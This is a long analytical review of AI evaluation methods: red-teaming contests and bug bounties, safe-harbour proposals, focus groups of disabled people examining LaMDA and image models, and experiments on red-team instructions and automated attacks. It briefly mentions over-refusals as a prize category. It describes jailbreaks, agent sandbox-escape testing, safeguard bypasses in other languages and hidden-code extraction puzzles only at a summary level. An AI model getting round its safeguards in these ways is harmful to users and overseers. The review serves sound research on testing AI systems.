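The rules account for what agents can now do. Participants work in sandboxes (closed test environments), and a person must stay in charge of each agent. Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent that starts doing things it shouldn't. The company also attacks its own sandboxes to see whether an agent could escape, and monitors the agents during the contest.

### What the prizes reward, and who wins them

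The success rate of a contest depends on what the organisers count as an attempt:

| Contest | Participants | Attempts | Successes | Successes per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, 2023 | 2,244 | 17,469 conversations | 2,702 | 15.5 |
| Gray Swan, spring 2025 | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | Over 62,000 | 3.4 |
| Gray Swan, late 2025 | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 | 3.2 |

The tasks and judges changed between contests, and the average DEF CON conversation contained over nine messages, so the last column does not show that models became five times safer. Even within one contest, the success rate depends heavily on the denominator. For spring 2025, the 12.7% is a share of user sessions, while the 3.4% is a share of attempts. In late 2025, 12.8% of the 67,634 attempts that participants submitted for judging succeeded, compared with 3.2% of all attempts.

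A count of successes also does not measure the number of different flaws. In spring 2025, part of the prize money depended on a participant's total number of successes, and the ten people with the most successes could get a fast-tracked job interview, according to Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming* page. Someone who had found a technique that worked on one model therefore had good reason to try it on the other 21. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that carried over to 21 of their 41 scenarios. They removed duplicates before counting, but only exact copies used against the same model in the same scenario, so a successful attack that differed by one word counted as a new success.

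Prizes can also encourage variety. The spring contest set aside $10,000 for people who found over-refusals, cases where an agent turns down a legitimate request. It required each person's entries to differ meaningfully from one another. Another $5,000 went to newcomers, at $100 each for the first 50 to succeed.

A few skilled participants produce many of the findings in contests. At DEF CON, the winner had 21 accepted submissions, while the average participant had 1.2. Dziemian and colleagues write that a small number of participants had a disproportionate influence on their results. Without two or three of those people, the success rates might have been quite different, even with the same models and rules.

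None of these groups is a representative sample of users. People at a hacking conference probably know more about computers than most chatbot users, and may care less about a clumsy answer on diabetes. The June 2025 version of Gray Swan's rules excludes under-18s and residents of several countries, so its contests can't include the teenagers some testers say they are trying to protect. A technical background isn't essential, since the best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. But Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that agents take more expertise to attack than chatbots did, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The Arena's chat channel has about 15,000 members, and he said the community would be shrinking without the company's efforts to keep people interested. The relaunched platform has beginners' challenges and training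 certificates, partly for this reason.

Contest attackers also have advantages that criminals often lack. In the late 2025 contest, they could read the conversation that preceded their attack and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single attack, rather than an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. The term "upper bound" is too strong, because more skilled attackers might do better.

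Comparisons between models in one contest are more reliable than the attack success rates alone. The late-2025 organisers gave each participant a different set of anonymous model names and made the default choice effectively random, so people couldn't concentrate on a famous model. Between 130 and 160 people attacked most of the models. Differences in who attacked which model are unlikely to explain a seventeenfold gap, from 0.5% to 8.5%, but smaller gaps are less certain. In the spring contest, OpenAI's o3 was added after participants had had weeks of practice, which may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it.

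### Bug bounties

AI Village described the 2023 exercise at DEF CON as a search for "single examples of the model behaving poorly". In 2024, the organisers changed the format and asked for documented flaws. *To Err is AI* (2024) reports that 495 hackers took part in an open-ended bounty on OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI.

A flaw qualified only if it was missing from OLMo's model card, the published description of what the model is for and how well it works. A winner explains this rule in *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Participants prepared their evidence with Inspect, an open-source testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute. A panel from OLMo's safety programme then decided whether each report showed that the documentation needed changing, and paid cash for those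 that did.

An arithmetic error that earned points in 2023 would have earned none in 2024 if the model card already warned about arithmetic. Participants in 2024 had to make a claim about the model and support it, so each accepted report contains more than a single bad conversation. However, this work is slower, and the developer's representatives decide whether the developer's own description is wrong. In Gray Swan's spring contest, a government institute heard the appeals instead.

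Other bounties are limited to particular kinds of failure. In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a new "universal" jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards across many topics. Such a bounty costs the developer little if nobody succeeds. But a month without reports, like any test that finds nothing, is hard to interpret, since the reward may be too small.

The terms overlap in practice. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* calls Gray Swan's October 2026 event a "public bug bounty", though, like a contest, it has predefined scenarios, weekly releases and a deadline.

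### Testing without permission

Contests and bounties permit participants to attack systems within limits. Gray Swan's 2025 rules required people to write their attacks by hand, submit them through its platform, and not share successful ones until it had awarded the prizes.

Someone who attacks a commercial chatbot uninvited has no such protection, even if they mean to report what they find. They often break the terms of service, and the developer can close their account. In the United States they may also worry about liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against unauthorised access to computers. Fear of either can stop researchers from testing a system or publishing the results.

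In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked the major AI developers to commit to a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal one, a developer promises not to take legal action against people who do safety research in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Under the technical one, it promises not to suspend their accounts for that research. The paper argued that developers' existing access programmes were a poor substitute because they reached few people and were not independent of the companies.

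Developers can fairly object that a person who wants dangerous information can claim to be doing research. To address this, the proposal would let a trusted third party, such as a university, vouch for researchers, though this would protect academics better than people outside such institutions. A developer can waive only its own legal claims, so if an attack on an agent reaches another company's server, the developer's promise doesn't bind that company or a public prosecutor.

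### The Arlington exercise and its unpublished report

In October 2024 Humane Intelligence, one of the DEF CON organisers, held a smaller exercise in Arlington, Virginia, during CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) gives the organisers' account. The organisers chose the testers from the 30 highest scorers in an online round that was part of the NIST pilot. They selected by score to find capable attackers from outside the usual professions, and to some extent this worked. One tester with a doctorate in the humanities wrote in a blog post, *Red Teaming 2*, that developers now have to worry about people with that background breaking their models.

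Two teams attacked products from four companies that had applied to take part. They looked for failures in six risk categories from NIST's guidance on generative AI and judged whether the guidance was useful for such testing.

Most public information about the results comes from WIRED's reporting, which The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* summarises. About 40 people attended. The targets were Meta's language model Llama, the modelling platform Anote, Synthesia's generator of video avatars and a security system from Robust Intelligence, now part of Cisco. The testers found 139 new ways round the safeguards in two days. Llama, for example, gave out information about joining terrorist groups when testers wrote in Russian or one of three Indian languages. Participants also found some of NIST's categories too vague to use.

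The organisers and testers wrote a report, but nobody published it. The blogger confirmed this in *unofficial publication* (2025) and noted that the date was January 2025, the month the US administration changed. Several people told WIRED that officials had withheld the report to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden too, so the change of administration may not be the whole explanation.

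It is therefore well established that the report stayed unpublished, but the reason given for this comes from unnamed sources. Without the report, outsiders can't tell how serious the 139 failures were, how many occurred in each of the four products, or how many were versions of the same weakness. The paper by Kennedy and colleagues describes the design but doesn't count the findings, and it refers to the government partner only as "undisclosed".

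### What the public gets to decide

Kennedy and colleagues nonetheless argue for more exercises of this kind. They say in-house teams may know too much about the system, come from similar backgrounds and rely on the developer's own classification of harms. Organisers of a public exercise can recruit people from across a country who understand local norms, and smaller companies get testing they might not be able to arrange themselves. Kennedy's group also worked with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority on an exercise that looked for cultural bias in nine countries and languages. Several members of the group organise such events, so they have an interest in the argument, although Microsoft gives much the same reason for its alliance with universities.

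Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are more critical in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a 2025 report based on 26 interviews and observation at three public events. They ask whether the public in these exercises is "an object being secured, or a resource being used". Their main complaint is that developers invite people to test existing systems but give them no say in what to build. Like Majumdar and colleagues, they want testers to examine the organisation behind the model.

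They value public events for teaching people how AI systems fail, and don't want to abolish them. They also argue for participation more broadly, because the public has a stake in how developers define harm and people's everyday experiences of harm should influence a system early in its development.

The contests support much of this criticism. DEF CON's organisers wrote the 21 tasks, and Gray Swan and its partners wrote the scenarios, with sponsorship from companies whose models were among the targets. Thousands of participants could find new routes to a listed harm but had little opportunity to add a harm to the list. If the supermarket from the earlier example offered a prize for any meal plan below the minimum daily energy intake, the woman on fixed doses of insulin could not win it by pointing out that her carbohydrates came too late in the day. The OLMo bounty would have suited her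 better, because participants could propose flaws themselves. She would still have needed to document the problem with testing software and persuade the model's own safety panel, after the model was finished.

A contest also needs an existing system to attack. Before a system is built, developers can learn what the public wants from it or fears about it only by asking people, and the skills that win prizes are of little help in answering those questions.

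## Focus groups that try out and discuss a model

In some focus groups on AI, participants question a model live and discuss its answers. In others, they discuss the AI tools they already use, without trying a model in the session. Both produce opinions about AI, but only sessions where the group sees a model's outputs also produce a record of what a particular system did.

*I wouldn't say offensive but* (Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest published account of a session with a live model. It covers 19 focus groups in which 56 disabled adults talked with LaMDA, a dialogue model that Google described in 2022. Four of the seven researchers worked at Google.

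### Setting up a group

Gadiraju and colleagues recruited participants through an outside firm and asked applicants about their disabilities in a screening survey. For *I Don’t Trust it, but I Use it*, Johnson, Lewis and colleagues (2026) approached seven community organisations for disabled people and recruited from four of them. Fraudulent applicants also responded, some using other participants' identities. The researchers began checking responses by hand and required everyone to keep their cameras on. If an impostor still got into a session, they discarded the whole group's data, because the other participants might have reacted to what the impostor said.

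Organisers also have to decide whether to mix people from different backgrounds. Díaz, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI*, began with a group from several professions, but the conversation drifted to subjects such as regulation abroad. They then held a separate session for each profession. *Large Language Models as Information Sources* (2025), a study of health information, ran six groups and kept health professionals apart from people with personal experience of the topic, so that the latter would feel comfortable. Johnson and colleagues deliberately put people with different disabilities together. Some of Gadiraju and colleagues' LaMDA groups turned out to be all blind or all deaf because of how the firm scheduled interpreters and captions. The researchers list this as a limitation, since a mixed group might have brought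 out conflicting needs, but it let participants discuss problems they all knew well.

Market researchers may seat up to twelve people in a group. Gadiraju and colleagues usually had three, which gave each person time to lead a conversation with the model. (The group sizes in their paper add up to 20 groups and 59 people. Sixteen groups of three, instead of the stated 17, would give the right totals.)

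The moderator works from a guide, which for LaMDA contained six opening prompts. Each prompt asked for a story about "a person with disabilities" doing something ordinary, such as their job or an outing with friends. The researchers had tried many wordings and kept those that led to detailed answers about disability without trying to provoke offensive ones. Each group got three of the six prompts. The moderator typed the first one and asked participants whether the chatbot made assumptions about disability, whether anyone could find the answer harmful, why the chatbot might have answered that way, and whether the answer surprised them. Participants then agreed on follow-up questions and tried other wordings. If time remained, they wrote their own prompts.

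In the health study, moderators asked ChatGPT and Google's AI Overview (the summary above search results) questions adapted from real social media posts. Participants thought aloud as they read the answers and could also suggest questions.

People who use a model live can follow up on something odd, but the model may answer the same prompt differently in each session, so a difference between two groups may come from the model rather than the people. Prepared outputs avoid this problem but don't allow follow-up. Gadiraju and colleagues used both methods. After the session, each participant filled in a survey about conversations that another group had held, based on the three prompts their own group had not seen.

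Researchers usually record and transcribe the sessions, then label passages of the transcript by theme. Disabled participants may need other arrangements. Johnson and colleagues sent questions in advance to people who asked for them, accepted typed answers in the chat and allowed extra time in two sessions for people who communicate through speech devices or text.

A transcript of the conversation with the model isn't enough by itself. In the pilot for *MonitrLLM* (2026), a system for collecting a community's own chatbot conversations, users added information about the conversations that led to findings the researchers could not have made from the transcripts alone.

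### What participants add to one another's answers

Most qualitative research on disabled people's use of AI relies on individual interviews. Johnson and colleagues chose focus groups because participants can build on one another's experiences and support one another, though they acknowledge that some people will not share sensitive experiences in a group.

In one LaMDA session, for example, the chatbot told a story about Tom, who sat in his wheelchair cheering for his friends while they played basketball and wished he could join in. The group asked why he couldn't, and the chatbot replied that his friends had told him it was because he was in a wheelchair. Participants objected that wheelchair basketball is well established, and one mentioned the existing leagues. The story had seemed only slightly sad until the follow-up question led the chatbot to make a plain factual error. In a group,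 one person can think of such a question and another can supply the fact that exposes the mistake.

Disagreement is also worth recording. One participant in the LaMDA study thought it was too easy to call an answer offensive when "it's AI, you know?" Another argued that a chatbot trained on far more material than any person could read should do better than a person. The two applied different standards to the same system, and averaging their ratings would have hidden this.

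Johnson and colleagues heard opposing views on writing style. A dyslexic Black man who types in slang and abbreviations was glad that his AI tools understood him and replied in standard English, so he didn't have to adjust his own language. Other participants feared that AI-edited text would lose their authentic voice. A developer building a benchmark for whether a model respects a user's way of writing would have to decide which of these preferences the model should follow, or have it ask the user.

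### The stories LaMDA told

When a prompt didn't specify a disability, LaMDA mentioned wheelchairs most often. Missing limbs were also common. When one group asked for an invisible disability, LaMDA wrote a story about a girl with no arms or legs.

Many of the characters depended on rescue. In one story, a man in a wheelchair couldn't cross the street because there was no ramp, so a little girl carried him. Other characters' friends lifted them out of their wheelchairs or pushed them into water. A participant who uses a wheelchair compared these stories with his own experience of strangers in grocery shops pushing him out of their way without asking.

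Another story was about John, a man without legs who was tired of people laughing at him. He became a hugely successful comedian and earned enough to buy two new legs. Participants recognised the pattern as "inspiration porn", a term from disability activism for stories that use disabled people to make a non-disabled audience feel good. One said "the bot has a non-disabled mind".

Participants rarely called the answers offensive or toxic. They preferred to say that an answer wasn't exactly offensive but was simplistic, unconstructive, or something else they tried to name. In the survey, they proposed 33 further terms for judging an answer, including "dehumanizing" and "violation of autonomy". They wanted to keep the usual questions about toxicity and add to them. Gadiraju and colleagues used these responses to draw up six questions for people who label model outputs, one of which asks how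 far a statement violates a person's autonomy.

Gadiraju and colleagues say they did not set out to evaluate the model systematically, and they leave measuring how often each pattern occurs to later work. Participants blamed the training data, which is plausible, but they had not seen that data. Their comments are much better evidence of what is wrong with a story than of why the model produced it.

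### Generated images, and later tests

*They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack, 2024) reports on eight focus groups in which 25 disabled people discussed images from text-to-image models, which produce a picture from a written description. The models repeatedly produced the same reductive figure for each disability. Participants disliked how much they had to rework a prompt to get varied results. They suggested that a model should offer several different images for one prompt, and that people who publish an image should show the prompt with it. Participants disagreed about how models should represent disability, and the paper treats this disagreement as a problem for anyone designing an evaluation.

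Later tests of image models have found much the same. *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024) repeated part of this work automatically, using a program that detects objects and attributes in a large set of images. Nearly 100% of the pictures for "a person with a disability" contained a wheelchair, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. For "a chronic illness", the model often showed people in hospital beds with their faces covered. People with a limb difference usually wore shorts, apparently to make it visible. *Disability Representations* (Tevissen, 2024) tested several popular models and found that most of the disabled people in their images looked old and sad and used manual wheelchairs.

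*Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reported persistent imbalances in images from Stable Diffusion XL and DALL·E 3. Both models date from 2023, so the result is weak evidence about the newest models.

Mack, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images* that participants wanted the people in their images to "look" disabled, which sometimes led them to perpetuate stereotypes. Chronic pain, for example, is hard to show in a picture. If a developer removes the wheelchair from most images, users may therefore complain that the people no longer look disabled.

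The later evidence on text is less direct. Johnson and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 ranked CVs lower when they included disability-related achievements, such as a leadership award. This is a different kind of bias against disabled people from that in LaMDA's stories. Since LaMDA is long out of date, the 2023 findings are now most useful as a list of things to look for in newer chatbots.

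### Why an automated score would miss the pity and the wheelchairs

John's story would probably pass a toxicity classifier, a program that estimates how rude or hostile a text is. Perspective, a widely used classifier from Google, defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. The story is polite, and the people who laugh at John are clearly in the wrong. A program that scores sentiment might rate it highly, because John ends up successful and happy. Participants objected to the assumption that success for a man without legs means buying some. No single word expresses that assumption, so a reader has to infer it from the plot, which is easier for someone who has met people who think that way.

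*Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha, 2024) compared toxicity classifiers' ratings with those of disabled people. Its 200 social media comments included 175 that were ableist (prejudiced against disabled people), 113 of them implicitly, like the patronising "Wow, you're so brave for living with a disability." Three commercial classifiers gave the ableist comments an average toxicity score of 2.46, while disabled raters, using a ten-point scale, gave them 7.07. These averages include open slurs and threats, so they don't show how large the gap is for polite comments. The comments also came from people, and a chatbot's condescension may read differently.

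Replacing the classifier with a language model doesn't reliably fix this. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude also rated the toxicity of the comments well below the disabled raters. When Phutane and colleagues asked about ableism instead, GPT-4, Claude and Llama gave higher scores than disabled people did, especially to comments that weren't ableist. In *Beyond Keywords*, Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2025) tested four language models on text about autistic people and found a possible reason. The models recognised the vocabulary of autism but tended to rely on keywords, while human raters considered the context, the speaker and the likely effect. Newer models may well do better, but evaluators who want to use one as a judge should first compare its ratings with those of disabled people.

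Another reason an automated score misses the wheelchairs is that the fault appears only across many pictures. One picture of a woman in a wheelchair is fine, but a hundred pictures of "a person with a disability" should not all contain one. A program that scores each picture separately will pass all hundred. A bias score that compares groups could miss the fault too, because it treats disabled people as a single group. If it checks whether a model describes disabled and non-disabled characters equally warmly, the model could get a perfect result while giving every disabled character a wheelchair.

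This fault is easy to count once somebody has pointed it out, as the automated repeat of the image study showed. Pity is harder to count because it involves no object that a program could detect.

### Discussions of everyday use and of work

Johnson and colleagues held seven focus groups with 20 disabled people, 17 of whom used generative AI. No participant trusted it unconditionally, but many used it because they had no good alternative. One participant, whose professor had shouted at them over the tone of an email, now has ChatGPT rewrite their messages to sound professional. A deaf student used AI transcription on Zoom because her school hadn't provided transcription, and thought she might otherwise have had to retake the course.

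One participant, a blind designer, sent a chatbot a screenshot of a form and asked which items she had selected. It answered that they were the ones with red check marks. The answer may have been accurate and would pass any toxicity test, but she couldn't use it. Another participant, who is Black, said that when she asked about her diabetes without mentioning her race, the answers didn't relate to her. These accounts suggest good test items, but they are not test results, because participants were describing past use of more than a dozen tools, and the paper doesn't include the prompts, answers or versions behind most of what they said.

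The study by Díaz and colleagues is even less like a test of one system. In October and November 2023, they held seven sessions with 30 US technology workers on "humanlike" AI. They read out deliberately simple statements, such as that humanlike AI had made the participant's job easier. Each participant voted to agree, disagree, accept both positions or accept neither, then explained why. Voting first gets a view from everyone before the more talkative participants start speaking.

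Participants had different ideas of what "humanlike" means. Some associated it with the back-and-forth of conversation, while one thought ChatGPT's comma errors seemed human. Their worries varied with their jobs. Policy analysts talked about fraud, and one had left her previous company partly because it couldn't keep up with realistic AI-generated identity documents. A researcher who interviews users said that one interviewee had asked her whether she was an AI. Only three policy analysts took part, too few to represent their profession.

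| Study | Groups | People | What participants discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gadiraju and colleagues | 19 | 56 | Replies from LaMDA, which they questioned live |
| Mack | 8 | 25 | Images from text-to-image models |
| Johnson and colleagues | 7 | 20 | Their own use, or refusal, of many AI tools |
| Díaz and colleagues | 7 | 30 | Humanlike AI in their work |

### How many groups are enough

Researchers often stop holding groups when they reach saturation, the point at which further sessions yield few new themes. The research organisation FHI 360 notes in *Riddle me this* that researchers can recognise that point only during or after the analysis, but most have to budget for a number of groups beforehand.

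In *How Many Focus Groups Are Enough?*, Guest, Namey and McKenna (2017) analysed 40 groups in which African American men in Durham, North Carolina, discussed how they seek health care, and noted the group in which each theme first appeared. The first group yielded 64% of the themes, the first three 84% and the first six 90%. The pattern held when the researchers shuffled the order of the groups, in case the early ones had been unusually rich in themes. They concluded that two or three groups bring out about 80% of themes, and that three are enough to find the most common ones.

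As with the random conversations with the meal planner, a small sample of focus groups easily misses rare themes. If the groups are independent, three of them have a 12.5% chance of missing a theme that comes up in half of all groups, and a 73% chance of missing one that comes up in a tenth of them. For the rarer theme, the chance is still 53% with six groups and 14% with 19. In a test of an AI system, the rare theme may be the one that matters most, such as a danger that only people with an uncommon condition would recognise.

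Understanding a theme can also take more groups than identifying it. In *What Influences Saturation?*, Hennink, Kaiser and Weber (2019) studied ten focus groups of South Asian adults in Atlanta discussing diabetes. Four groups were enough to identify the range of issues, but the researchers needed more to understand what those issues meant to people. They had divided participants by age and sex, and found that one group of each type identified the issues, while a second gave a fuller understanding. By that standard, the one session Díaz and colleagues held per job is adequate for listing workers' concerns but a weak basis for comparing the jobs, which they say they didn't intend to do.

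Díaz and colleagues say they reached saturation, but they had planned their sessions by job. Hennink and colleagues regard this combination as common and unsatisfactory. They cite a review of 220 focus-group studies in which many researchers claimed saturation but held exactly the number of groups they had fixed at the start. Braun and Clarke, in *To saturate or not to saturate?*, object to defining a number of groups at which thematic analysis becomes saturated. They also question the idea that themes "emerge" from the data, as if the analyst had no part in forming them.

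These numbers are also hard to apply to AI because the men in Durham were all discussing the same subject, whereas people who question a live model may see different answers in every session. A new theme can come from a new participant or a new output, and the search for themes may have to start again when the model is updated. In the LaMDA study, only nine or ten of the 19 groups, on average, saw each opening prompt. Gadiraju and colleagues report that themes stayed consistent across groups, which suggests that 19 groups were enough to find the main faults of that model with those prompts.

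### Limits of group discussion

A confident speaker can dominate a group, and the others may give opinions they think are acceptable. Keeping groups small and having each participant lead a conversation in turn both help. Johnson and colleagues also invited people to add to their views after the session. Díaz and colleagues argue that acceptable opinions are informative because they reveal the norms of a profession. That is reasonable for a study of professional attitudes, but less helpful to an evaluator who wants to know whether an answer hurt a participant. The private survey in the LaMDA study addresses this better, although participants completed it after the discussion, which may have influenced their answers.

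Moderators can influence what participants notice. In the health study, they explained that language models can be inaccurate and then asked people to judge the answers, which may have made them look for errors. The LaMDA moderator asked whether an answer might be offensive or harmful. But most participants said that "offensive" was the wrong word and offered their own, so the study's main finding can't have come only from her question. She also did the first round of labelling on the transcripts. She did not identify as disabled, but others on the team did, and the team discussed the themes together.

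In *Toward Community-Led Evaluations of Text-to-Image AI Representations of Disability, Health, and Accessibility* (2025), researchers gave 21 people with disabilities, health conditions or access needs more control by asking them to write and edit their own image prompts. The researchers argue that evaluations led by researchers treat participants as consumers. Their participants raised harms involving race and class that earlier work had not discussed. But when everybody writes a different prompt, it's harder to tell whether two people disagree or have just seen different images.

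The samples are small, and their makeup depends on who does the recruiting. In the LaMDA study, 20 of the 56 participants were blind, two were deaf and one was non-verbal, and the published list of disability categories has no heading for mental illness. Phutane and colleagues recruited 170 disabled people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 58% of them reported a psychological disorder. Both groups count as "disabled people", but they could easily notice different things about the same chatbot. A focus group doesn't have to be representative to find problems, but it can find only those its members can notice, so a group without deaf people may say nothing about sign language.

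Taking part can be unpleasant. After reading several stories that misrepresented wheelchair users, one participant who uses a wheelchair said "this is becoming too brutal for me". Gadiraju and colleagues paid participants $450 for about three hours, partly because of the risk of distress. Johnson and colleagues, whose participants didn't have to read such stories, paid $50 for 90 minutes. For *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), researchers signed contracts with three disability organisations, which received financial support for three to four months of work. Each organisation had its own project lead and was to assemble 400 annotated images. This arrangement gives participants more say over the research but requires much more work from them than an afternoon's discussion.

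Readers can easily mistake people's views about AI in general for evidence about one system. Participants arrive with opinions from the news and other chatbots, and several in the LaMDA study said they had expected little, which may have made them lenient. A comment can count against a particular model only if it includes something to check. One of Johnson and colleagues' participants said that a question about a string of Python code got a useful answer in English, but that the Spanish version returned information about snakes. An evaluator can put both questions to a named model. Another participant said that she didn't trust any generative AI tool, which a developer ought to know but can't test on a model.

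## Experiments on what changes the findings

The findings of a red team or focus group depend partly on the system and partly on the instructions people get, the material they see, how they work, and who or what judges the results. Researchers can separate these influences by changing one and keeping the others the same. The comparison is weaker if people choose their own version of the exercise, because people who choose different versions may also differ in skill or patience.

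### Rewriting a red team's instructions

Feffer and Sinha's industry cases suggested that detailed instructions narrow testers' search and loose ones waste some of their effort. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the effect in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They first reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 with automated ones. The instructions differed in thirteen respects, including their length, the harm they named and what they forbade. One exercise just asked people to make the AI behave badly, while some instructions ran to more than 500 words. Two exercises that supposedly tested the same system for the same harm could have almost entirely different instructions.

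The researchers then took five real sets of instructions for human testers, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set to name a particular harm, producing one version for each combination of three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to people's autonomy) and three levels of detail, or 45 versions in all. For physical harm, the broadest version named only physical harm, the middle one named loss of life, and the most specific added a request for instructions for making a particular poison.

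A small language model, GLM-4.7-Flash, did the testing instead of people. It wrote 100 attack prompts for each of the 45 sets and revised them based on the replies. It attacked five models whose weights anyone can download, for a total of 22,500 attacks (45 × 100 × 5), of which 20,812 gave usable results. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored the replies on a ten-point scale, and a score of six or more counted as a success.

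| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / in some detail / specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

The average for specific instructions combines opposite effects. For physical harm and autonomy, success fell with each increase in detail. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%. Against GLM-5.2, the largest target, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions mentioned only physical harm, but 5.1% succeeded when they mentioned loss of life. Feffer and colleagues think that naming a severe harm triggers refusals in a well-defended model, while a broad request can avoid them. A broad instruction may also let the attacker succeed with a milder harm, since the success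 rate counts mild and grave harms equally. More specific instructions could therefore produce a lower success rate but more serious findings.

The results for length, examples and definitions are less certain because the researchers didn't assign these features, which came with the five templates. A template's nine versions either all have examples or all lack them, so the gap between 21.7% and 14.4% comes from comparing only five templates, however many attacks each one produced. Anything else that the templates with examples have in common could explain the gap. A stronger test would add examples to a template that lacks them and remove them from one that has them.

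Feffer and colleagues conclude that the focus of an exercise matters nearly as much as the system under test. In their statistical model, a typical change of target system multiplied the odds of a successful attack by about 1.31, and a typical change in the kind of harm multiplied them by about 1.24. Starting from a success rate of 17%, those changes would raise it to about 21% and 20%, respectively. Their conclusion is a fair reading, but I hesitate to call all of it a framing effect. In psychology, a framing effect occurs when people choose differently because the same problem is worded differently, whereas a tester who looks for psychological harm instead of physical harm has a different problem. Specificity, length, examples and definitions together explained only about 6% of the variation in whether an attack worked. Adding the target, the template and the kind of harm brought this to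 about 10%.

The same patterns appeared when a more powerful commercial model was the attacker and when it was the target. But language models react even to meaningless formatting changes, so the simulation could exaggerate how much new wording would affect a human red team. People can ask the organisers what they meant, or ignore the instructions and follow a hunch. Feffer and colleagues say that their simulations are no substitute for experiments with people.

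Their main recommendation is still sound. They want anyone who reports an attack success rate to publish the instructions or, if the wording is dangerous, to describe them under the thirteen headings. This would take almost no effort and would help readers interpret an exercise that finds no harm of a given kind.

### Stories and a discussion with AI personas

Focus-group organisers also decide what people see and hear before they give their views. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 45 people to three groups of 15. Everyone attended a short tutorial and then described at least two good and two bad uses of an AI system. The control group went straight from the tutorial to this task. The story-only group first read two AI-written stories about a health product, such as one that estimates the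 carbohydrate in a meal from a photograph. The product helped in one story and did harm in the other. The third group explored similar stories in an interactive discussion of about 15 minutes.

Two people sorted the harms that participants described into 17 types. The groups named similar numbers of harms, but the control group's were much more alike. Damage to health or well-being, loss of a service or benefit, and violation of privacy made up 49 of its 62 harms (79%), compared with 43% of the interactive group's. The interactive group also mentioned economic loss, for example, which neither of the other two groups did.

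The researchers measured the spread with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of named harms that belong to type i. Entropy is zero if every harm is of the same type and reaches its maximum, about 4.09 for 17 types, if all types are equally common. Raising 2 to the power of H gives a more intuitive figure, the number of equally common types that would have the same entropy.

| Condition | Harms named | Types named | Entropy | Equivalent number of equally common types |
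|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 62 | 7 | 2.329 | 5.0 |
| Story-only | 69 | 10 | 2.927 | 7.6 |
| Interactive story | 68 | 17 | 3.701 | 13.0 |

The benefits that people named showed the same pattern, with entropies of 2.407, 3.242 and 3.868.

The interactive group named all 17 types, but four of them rest on a single mention each, and the two people who did the sorting agreed only moderately. The move away from the three most obvious harms is more convincing. Zhao and colleagues report that all the differences are highly significant, but their test statistic for the control and interactive groups is about 686, which is implausible for 30 people. They probably treated computer-generated resamples of the data as new observations. The difference may well be real, but the paper doesn't give a reliable estimate of its uncertainty.

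Participants in the interactive condition talked with a language model, GPT-4o-mini, and not with one another. The model played a moderator and two experts, who discussed the product while the participant asked questions or gave opinions. The experiment therefore left out both the exchange of experiences that Johnson and colleagues wanted from focus groups and the risk that a confident speaker will dominate, so it doesn't show that focus groups find more kinds of harm than individuals do.

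Some of the extra variety may also have come from the program, if the AI experts mentioned harms that participants then wrote down. Sessions in the interactive condition lasted 45 to 55 minutes, compared with 30 to 45 in the control condition, so people had longer to think. Most participants had a technical background. Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with 150 simulated participants and got the same order of results, but this is evidence only of how a language model responds to stories.

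I think the effect of preparation on the range of answers does carry over to focus groups. People who had just read two short stories gave a wider range of answers than people who had only attended the tutorial. If a focus group raises only privacy and health, the moderator's opening material may be one reason. A wider range of answers may not be accurate, though, because participants were imagining what a product might do and nobody checked whether it could. By contrast, the groups that questioned LaMDA could point to the story about Tom and the basketball game.

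### People and programs on the same targets

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) compared manual and automated attacks on 30 puzzles. The puzzles are on Crucible, a free site run by the researchers' employer, the security company Dreadnode. Users try to make a protected language model reveal a hidden code, and the site automatically checks whether they have succeeded. Between February 2024 and March 2025, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts.

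The researchers treated each user's work on each puzzle as one case. Users solved 47.6% of the cases they tackled by hand alone. They solved 69.5% of the 347 cases in which they used a program for at least some of the work. Within those 347, they solved 76.9% of the cases when they used only programs and 63.1% when they combined both methods.

Successful solutions by people took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated solutions. The paper describes this as about five times faster, but its figures make it nearly eight. Few people write a program for a puzzle they can solve in two minutes, so the automated times come disproportionately from the harder puzzles, as Mulla and colleagues acknowledge.

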